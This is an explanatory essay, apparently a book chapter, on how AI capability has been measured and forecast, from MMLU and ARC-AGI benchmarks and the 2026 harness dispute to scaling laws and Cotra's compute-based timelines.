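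Even so, this was the first clear sign of adaptation in a general question answerer. Watson needed an engineer to adapt it to a new kind of puzzle, while a GPT-3 user could set a new task in a few lines of text. GPT-2 had shown a little of this ability in 2019, but it answered only 4 percent of the web-search questions correctly.

GPT-3 still fell far short of the clerk, who learned to price parcels from a few cases and remembered how the next day. It needed up to a hundred examples to recover two thirds of the words, and it could hardly ever reverse a word, however many examples it saw. These tasks were hard partly because it received text as tokens, often whole words, rather than as letters. It would probably have failed on the tariff for the same reason. Its input could hold only about 1,400 words, and it had needed far more text in training than a person encounters in a lifetime.

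### MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that became the standard measure of language models' knowledge. Students collected nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions from free online sources such as practice exams. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent on average.

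| Who or what took the exam | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without special training, recruited online | 2020 | 34.5% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% |
| Flan-PaLM, from Google | 2022 | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% |
| Experts in each subject (an estimate) | 2020 | 89.8% |

OpenAI reported the later two model scores. The experts' figure is partly guesswork, because Hendrycks and colleagues had real results for only some of the exams. It is also based on a different expert for each subject, and no one person would come close to it in all 57.

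UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other sets of questions, scored slightly higher than GPT-3 in 2020, at 48.9 percent. Size clearly helped, since smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance, but it was not the only source of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the test, and expected it to be an "enduring" goal.

MMLU remained useful for comparing leading models for about four years. By the spring of 2024, two of OpenAI's leading models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, scored only about one point apart on it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, they were nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version from that year with ten options per question. Leading models' scores on MMLU-Pro then also became high and close together. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, scored 89.3 percent, and by early 2026 the top fifteen models all scored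 at least 87 percent. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, replaced MMLU-Pro in its main index with tests closer to paid work.

MMLU is now saturated: the best models score too close to the top for their results to distinguish them. Some of the remaining errors are due to faults in the exam. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck 5,700 of the questions and estimated that 6.5 percent of the whole exam was faulty. In virology, the share was more than half. For example, the answer marked correct on one question was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Even a model that knew everything would lose marks on such questions, so the exam may not measure improvement beyond a score in the low nineties.

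### Memorized text or general skill

It was still unclear what the models were doing when they scored well. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together patterns from their training text without understanding its meaning. On this view, an exam mostly tested how much similar material a model had been trained on.

Critics had plenty of evidence of GPT-3's weaknesses. It could recite the order of operations in arithmetic, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, it chose 23 with 97.5 percent confidence. The correct answer is 46, and 23 is the number of pairs. The model also did better at college medicine than at elementary mathematics, which would be very unusual for a student.

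Tests with altered questions supported the same conclusion. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed only the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and models' scores fell. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores much more. When a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were rather small, several models subtracted five. Students make this kind of mistake too, but a model with a secure grasp of the method should have done just as well when only the numbers changed.

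The most direct worry was that the training text had included the test questions. OpenAI had tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model was too expensive. Brown and colleagues instead rescored the tests without the suspect questions, and most results barely changed. Hendrycks and colleagues found no sign that GPT-3 recognized the wording of their exam. Gema and colleagues were more suspicious of later models, which in law and formal logic agreed with the answer key as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, as a model trained on the key would. But some of the faulty questions were merely unclear, and a model could have chosen the listed answers to those without having been trained on them.

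People who thought the models had general skills pointed to their performance on new problems. GPT-3 got 80 percent of three-digit additions right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of these sums and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, a mistake that looking up an answer would be unlikely to produce. OpenAI scored GPT-4's exams both with and without the questions that had appeared in training, and reported the lower result. GPT-4 still reached about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam.

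The two sides were partly answering different questions. Copying could not explain the models' correct additions, but a reliable general method would not have failed because of an irrelevant detail about the size of a kiwi. The evidence up to 2024 fits a model with real skills that were less reliable on problems further from familiar forms. Those skills were weaker than the exam scores suggested, but they went well beyond repeating text.

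The memorization view has since faced a much harder test in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it, and it passed them all the next day.

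The proof refutes the claim that language models can only repeat or reshuffle what people have already worked out. Nobody had written it before, so the model can't have memorized it, and a proof checker would have rejected text that merely resembled mathematics, since a single invalid step is enough to fail. Claude surely used many known ideas, but so do human mathematicians, and if recombining known ideas can prove the Riemann hypothesis, "recombination" no longer describes a limitation.

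MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result therefore does not show that Claude could have found the proof alone. It is also little evidence about GPT-3. Critics in 2020 had good reasons to think GPT-3 often parroted its training text, and the models of 2026 had learned in additional ways.

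### From answering to acting

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a hard question may need more calculation than the model can do before the first word of its answer. If the model writes out intermediate steps, it can use them as input for the next ones. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then only has to add the two results. By 2022, researchers were getting better answers by putting worked solutions in the prompt. A later edition of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this method chain-of-thought prompting.

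In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without needing examples in the prompt. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with R1. During R1's training, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them against fixed rules, and training makes the better attempts more probable. For a mathematics problem, the rule can be whether the final answer is correct. Because such a model learns from its own successful attempts, human text no longer limits what it can practice.

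Developers also gave models tools. As Stanford HAI describes it, the model writes a request in a fixed format, another program carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. The request might be a web search, a calculation or a change to a file. With search, a model can use recent information and name its source, which restores some of what was lost in the move from Watson to language models. A reader still has to check that the source supports the answer.

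An agent is a model that repeats this cycle until it finishes a task. Suppose a passenger has left an umbrella on a train. A model that only answers questions can explain how to contact lost property, but an agent can look up which train the passenger took, find that it ended the day at Dunmore, and search the depot's records. If the search finds no umbrella, the agent can notice that staff there list items by color, search again for "black, folding", and ask the depot to put the umbrella on the morning train. It does this without a routine written for lost umbrellas, by combining what it learned in training with what it has just found out about the depot's records. Those findings are in its input, so in-context learning lets it change its next step.

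Participants in the 2013 discussion about Watson had wondered about a machine that was smarter than people but only answered questions. Once language models could answer well enough, their developers needed only about a year to turn them into systems that acted. On OSWorld, which tests agents on tasks on ordinary computers, the best success rate rose from about 12 percent to 66 percent over the period Stanford HAI covers, within six percentage points of the human rate.

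An agent keeps what it has learned only while that information stays in its input. When the task ends, the agent loses what it discovered about the depot's records unless the harness around the model saves a note for the next task involving a passenger's umbrella.

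## Tests of learning something new, 2019 to 2026

Exams like MMLU mostly measure what a system already knows. Before GPT-3 existed, François Chollet, an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough hand-built knowledge or training data.

One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a group of programs that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice games. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. The programs were very good at the situations they had practiced but had little ability to handle others. Watson's builders had improved its skill in both ways, with special routines for some categories and with thousands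 of old clues.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, this takes account of preparation. In simplified form, the definition is:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

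Priors are the knowledge a system has before it starts the task, and experience is what it gets from practice. Generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from the practice.

Suppose the railway's parcels office tries out a pricing machine alongside the clerk. After some practice, each prices 90 percent of the test parcels correctly. To compare them, we can count knowledge in units, each equal to the information one worked example provides.

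| | Machine | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 90 | 90 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.25 | 1 |
| Priors | 100 | 80 |
| Experience | 1,900 | 20 |
| Result | 0.011 | 0.9 |

The clerk's result is 80 times the machine's, although their scores are the same, because she needed a twentieth of the information and the test was harder for her. Most of the test parcels were close copies of ones the machine had practiced on.

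The numbers in this example are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get because nobody knows how to count everything a clerk knows before her first day. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's full version measures information by the length of computer programs, so neither can be calculated exactly.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that learning efficiently shows intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A surgeon who learned slowly for thirty years and now operates brilliantly gets little credit under Chollet's formula. But someone who wants to know whether a system could take on an unfamiliar job should care more about how efficiently it learns than about its skill at the old one.

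### Grid puzzles, each with its own rule

Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a small puzzle of this type, in which letters stand for colors and G is gray:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
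R . .     . . .      . B .     . . .      B . R     ? ? ?
. . .  →  . . .      . . .  →  . B .      . . .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     . . .      . G .     . G .      G . .     ? ? ?
. . .     R . .      . . .     . . .      . . .     ? ? ?
```

The first example could mean either that the colored cell moves down three places or that it falls to the bottom. In the second example, the blue cell moves only one place because a gray cell is in the way, and the gray cell does not fall. So in the test, the red cell falls to the bottom row and the blue cell stops just above the gray cell.

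The real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. They require only what Chollet called core knowledge, which people have from early childhood, such as knowing that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. This makes the priors of people and machines roughly equal. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits useful experience. A test score is therefore a rough measure of efficiency that doesn't require calculating the formula.

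ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The best result in 2024 was 53.5 percent, from test-time training, in which the program trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering it, slightly changing its weights. Language models that answered immediately did badly regardless of size. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, were the first to do much better.

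In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the first version. That year's winning entry, from a team at Nvidia, scored 24 percent. Faisal reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85 percent, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent.

#### Practice puzzles by the million

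By then, developers could also give a model skill at the puzzles through large amounts of training. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC format, solve them and check the solutions, and can then train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this produces millions of practice puzzles. Each private puzzle may still be new, but it will probably resemble several that the model has practiced on. The Nvidia team generated practice puzzles this way for its 2025 entry and also used test-time training.

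The foundation thinks something similar happened, by accident or on purpose, with the leading commercial models. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model called the number 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colors for those numbers, but the foundation's prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, so the model must have learned the color code in training.

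This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC puzzles, but not that practice accounts for its score. The results from 2026 are just as hard to interpret. Frieder describes a system that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several agents separately write programs that turn one grid into the other and test them on the examples, then another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. That is a sensible way to approach an unfamiliar puzzle, but one of the versions submitted also used weights trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Its score therefore reflects both reasoning on the spot and earlier practice.

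A small model can make some progress through practice alone. Faisal mentions one, trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, less than a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3. It scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winner scored on the private puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come with no instructions, and the prompt for AI models contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

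In an imaginary game of this kind, the player presses a key and a blue square moves left. Another key moves it up into a yellow bar, and a pattern in the corner rotates. The player notices a similar pattern beside a closed gap and guesses that the two have to match. After the square touches the bar twice more, the patterns match, the gap opens, and the next level begins. That level might have two bars, one of which undoes the effect of the other. In a real game, the first level is an easy lesson, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

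The foundation set up a small game studio to build the games, which contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The designers avoided resemblances to existing video games. To check that two games differed, the studio tested whether a single program less than half as long as two separate programs could solve both. It also made the private games different from the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

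#### Counting moves

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranked the people who had completed it by how many actions they took, and used roughly the middle person's count as the human baseline. A system's score for a level is:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human baseline}}{\text{system's actions}}\right)^2$$

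If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent, so trying moves at random earns almost nothing. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first.

The score therefore differs from the share of games a system can solve. A system that finished every level using about three and a half times as many actions as the baseline would score 8 percent. A system that played a few games well and failed the rest might get the same score.

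A score of 100 percent is also more demanding than it sounds. The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two out of ten people solved each one. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay records that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 percent in six months

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model at launch, scoring 0.5 percent. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation reviewed 160 of their attempts and attributed the failures to recurring reasoning errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

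| Result published in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

These scores are for private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. Its separate contest for open-source systems, which have to run offline on limited hardware, ended in December. The company Tufa Labs had the best score, 72.56 percent. No one won the $700,000 grand prize.

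According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. More reasoning also made it cheaper to run, because it needed fewer moves. In the standard harness, the medium reasoning setting scored 38.6 percent and cost about $48,000, while the maximum setting scored 62.7 percent and cost about $26,000.

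Astra was still expensive compared with a person. Its 99.9 percent run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. The score doesn't reflect this difference, because the formula counts only moves and sets no limit on computing time between them.

### The argument over the harness

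In July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI disputed the official score of 7.8 percent. The same model had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and solved old problems in mathematics, so they were puzzled that it did so badly at simple-looking games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), they attributed much of the low score to how the official harness handled the model's memory.

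After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, though the model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to work out the game again.

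ARC Prize replied that its official scores come from a standardized setup, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports this reply and a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked some features.

The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build some using three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. A harness like this can contain a lot of its builders' understanding of the games, which is the kind of built-in skill Chollet had warned about. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100 percent on all the public games by replaying human players' moves.

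The same worry applies to the results in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026). Their harness, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. Two Claude models together reached 99 percent on the public games with their weights unchanged. But the public games are easier than the private ones, and anyone can study them. Zeng and colleagues also had a second model replay any game on which the first scored below 80, and kept the better result.

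Unlike specially built harnesses, OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about games and work the same way when a model is writing software. The foundation's evidence against those harnesses was therefore not a good argument against the settings, and by September ARC Prize was publishing both scores. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward notes the model chose to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

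Each side had a reasonable idea of what the test should measure. The foundation wanted to know what a model can do by itself under the same conditions as its rivals, and it thought a truly general system would not need outside help to approach a new task. OpenAI wanted to know what people get when they use the model as its developer intended. The higher score seems more relevant to whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar task, since nobody would test a person's ability to learn by erasing their thoughts after every move. The Standard score is better for comparing companies. It also shows how well a model can choose what to write down, which matters for any job too long to fit in its input.

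The higher-scoring setup has the disadvantage that outsiders cannot read the preserved reasoning, which ARC Prize calls "opaque". In the Standard harness, an observer can at least see which rules of the game the model has written down.

The model deserves more credit for the near-perfect score than Constantin (2026) gave it in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-5.6 Sol had used much the same settings in July and reached only 38.3 percent, even though the games were easier. The Standard score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent between July and September, and a better harness is unlikely to account for the whole rise. Tufa Labs had come to a similar view in June while preparing its contest entry. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt performance, and that its gains came from better underlying models and from letting them see the games as images.

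In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation predicted that the best general ideas would move from external harnesses into the models, as had happened when chain-of-thought prompting led to o1. This appears to be happening. Schema made models write out a game's rules and plan with them, and two months later Astra was doing something similar in its own reasoning.

### What the score leaves out

In the spring, the foundation wrote that AI models could reason well only in subjects where they had a lot of knowledge and a program could check their answers. It called this strange, because people's reasoning isn't tied to their knowledge in that way. Astra's results are hard to reconcile with the foundation's claim, because the games require almost no knowledge and Astra learned most of their levels in fewer moves than the median tester.

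A supporter of the foundation's view could reply that Astra may have been trained on similar games. Developers had five months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's release to generate such games and train on them, as they could with the grid puzzles. The foundation's policy is to exclude systems specially prepared for the test, but it can't see how a commercial model was trained. The private games would still have contained rules that were new to the model, but training could have taught it the format and useful habits such as testing one key at a time.

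People also bring habits like these to the games, since many of the testers must have played video games for years. Practice before the test is therefore fair, but it counts as experience in Chollet's formula. The ARC-AGI-3 score includes only the moves a system makes during the test, not those it made in training, which may number in the millions. A system can therefore match people's scores after needing far more practice than they did. Astra can learn a small unfamiliar game as quickly as a person once the game begins, but its efficiency in Chollet's full sense is unknown because OpenAI has not said how much relevant practice it had.

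### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from experience without losing what it could already do. The clerk from the railway's parcels office learns this way, getting better at her job for years. Chollet left continual learning out of his formula to keep the mathematics simple, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test for it. The Standard harness keeps a model's notes between levels but not between games. A model starts its fifty-first game with the same weights and empty notes as its first.

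A system can keep more than this if developers let it save notes in files. Frieder's agents save notes this way, along with short programs they may reuse. The files remain available after the earlier part of the game has dropped out of the model's input. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who built the Duke harness, won first prize for papers in the 2026 contest with a different method. Their system keeps a complete record of the model's inputs and actions, which the model searches by writing code. This removes the need to predict which information will be useful later.

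Notes can help a system a great deal. If the parcels office hired a new, equally bright clerk every morning, and each began by reading a notebook that all the previous clerks had added to, the office would soon stop making mistakes about the tariff. But the notebook would be a poor way to teach a clerk how to calm an angry customer, or how to tell from the feel of a box that it is badly packed. It would also get longer every day, and an error in it could mislead every later clerk.

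The other approach is to change the weights. Test-time training does this, but the program usually discards the changes when it moves on to the next puzzle. Keeping them is difficult because the same weights store many skills. A change that improves one skill can damage another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT gave a model a passage, had it write study notes, and trained it on those notes. They used reinforcement learning to teach it to write more useful ones. The model then correctly answered 47 percent of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passages alone. But as it studied one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

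Experience does change the weights of today's models, but more slowly. Frieder's system records everything its agents do in a form that developers can use to train the next set of weights. Six hours into its nine-hour run, one ARC-AGI-3 entry switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning, but those weights had not been trained on the test games. People decide which records to use and when to train, and training produces a new version of the model. The railway's timetable program improved in a similar way, but a training run can improve thousands of skills at once without anyone writing a rule for each.

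#### Zero out of ten for memory

Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU, and many co-authors included lasting memory in their own definition of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 just under 60.

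One of the ten abilities is storing long-term memories, which Hendrycks and his co-authors describe as the capability to continually learn new information. It has three parts: linking one thing with another, remembering the meaning of something read or heard, and remembering it word for word. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) lists scores of zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 on all three. GPT-5 was much better overall, but this ability had not improved in the two and a half years between the models.

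Many later systems have had some form of saved notes, and the zeros do not measure them. Whether notes should count is disputed. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes long inputs and outside searches as ways to "fake persistence", which seems too strong. People also rely on diaries and filing cabinets, and an employer would not care where a machine kept its memories if it did the job better each month. The better objection is that notes may not capture everything worth learning.

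Reynolds also asks whether anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. With ten equally weighted abilities, a system that was perfect at nine but had no lasting memory would score 90 percent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* therefore also uses the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30, and a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

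The case of Henry Molaison suggests that this goes too far in the other direction. Brain surgery in 1953 left him almost unable to form new memories of facts and events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, could hold a conversation, and could follow new instructions as long as nothing distracted him. He could not have learned the parcels clerk's job, because by each morning he would have forgotten what the office was for, but few people would give him a zero for general intelligence.

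A direct test would let a system carry any information from one game to the next and measure whether it needed fewer moves for the fiftieth game than for the first. The games would need to have more in common than the ARC-AGI-3 games do, because the studio worked hard to ensure that learning one would not help with another.

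## Forecasts from measured trends, 2020 to 2026

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 100 percent over nine months in 2026. Forecasters cannot extend that trend, because 100 percent is the maximum score. To forecast from a trend, they need a quantity that can keep changing for years.

The polls had collected opinions, but from 2020 forecasters also had measurements. Some extrapolated from the trend in how well language models predict text, and others from the growth in computing. From 2025, some extrapolated from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

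### Scaling laws

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to measure a language model's prediction error. After the model reads "I really like", a program looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The program takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability, does the same for every other token in a test text, and averages the results. Researchers call this average the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a 25 percent chance would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69.

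In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a regular curve as they added weights, text or computing. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives an equation for each. A later textbook version, in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly:

$$L(C)=L_{\infty}+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

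- $L$ is the loss, and $C$ is the amount of computing used in training.
- $L_{\infty}$ is the floor.
- $A$ sets how far above the floor the curve starts.
- $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss falls. For computing, Kaplan's team found a value of about 0.05.

Suppose the floor is 0.5 and a first model has a loss of 1.0.

| Computing, compared with the first model | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
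| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 10 times | 0.446 | 0.946 |
| 100 times | 0.397 | 0.897 |
| 1,000 times | 0.354 | 0.854 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.251 | 0.751 |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 11 percent of the loss that remains above the floor, so halving that remainder takes about a million times as much computing. Because the improvement is predictable, a developer can train several small models, fit the curve to them, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. OpenAI accurately estimated GPT-4's loss this way, using models that needed a thousand to ten thousand times less computing.

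#### The 2022 correction

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the usual approximation for training computation, $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Kaplan's results suggested putting most of any extra computing into larger models.

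In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase both about equally, with roughly 20 tokens for each weight. Their equation separates the two sources of error:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The loss cannot fall below $E$. If the model is too small, the middle term dominates, and more text mostly repeats patterns that the model has no room to store. If there is too little text, the last term dominates, and the extra weights stay poorly trained.

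GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. By the 2022 rule, OpenAI should have used the same amount of computing to train a model of about 51 billion weights on a trillion tokens. DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many weights and used about the same amount of computing.

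The general shape of the scaling law survived, but the best way to use it changed within two years. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the fitted numbers hold only for a particular model design, kind of data and range of sizes. Forecasters who extend the curve therefore assume that nobody will find a better way to train models, so they tend to underestimate progress.

#### What a lower loss leaves open

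In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own files that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, at 0.156 a year. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

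In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls on AI companies to adopt the loss as a shared measure of progress. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with two years and nine months at the old rate.

Nobody could have predicted "groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76" from the loss curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul" predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. One difficulty is that the loss is an average over all tokens, so it can fall because a model has become better at predicting closing brackets or because it has begun to predict the next step of a proof.

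A small gain in accuracy per step can also make a large difference to a long task. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task less than 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly.

Some abilities get worse as models get larger, then improve. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 answered nearly all the questions correctly.

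The loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after this first stage of training. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable because OpenAI had added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Anyone who forecast from the loss alone would have expected little progress in those years.

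The recent acceleration may also be partly an artifact. During the period, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, and the test text was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

### The computing needed for a human-level system

Scaling laws connect computing with loss, but do not specify how much computing a human-level system would need. Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate this in 2020 for Open Philanthropy. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* was about transformative AI, which would change the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had four steps:

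1. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how quickly better methods will reduce that number.
3. Estimate how many calculations a company could afford each year, from the price of computing and the amount it would spend.
4. Find the year in which the affordable number passes the required one.

The first step is the hardest, because nobody has trained such a system. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. For the main ones, she started from the computing power of a human brain and estimated how much training a network of similar power would need. That amount depends on whether the system can learn from feedback every few seconds or has to wait up to years to find out whether a plan worked. For the most extreme anchor, she added up the calculations in the brains of all the animals that had ever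 lived.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra split 90 percent of her probability among the anchors and left 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

#### One wrong number

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the date depends on growth rates. GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> calculations to train. If a transformative system would take 10<sup>35</sup>, effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it) would have to grow a trillionfold from GPT-3's level.

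Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, the gap would close in about 22 years, by 2042. Her full model gave a later date, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. Epoch AI later measured the actual growth at 10.7 times a year, which would close the gap in about 12 years, by 2032.

Before the data-center boom, Cotra came close in forecasting how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her largest error was expecting methods to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200 percent a year.

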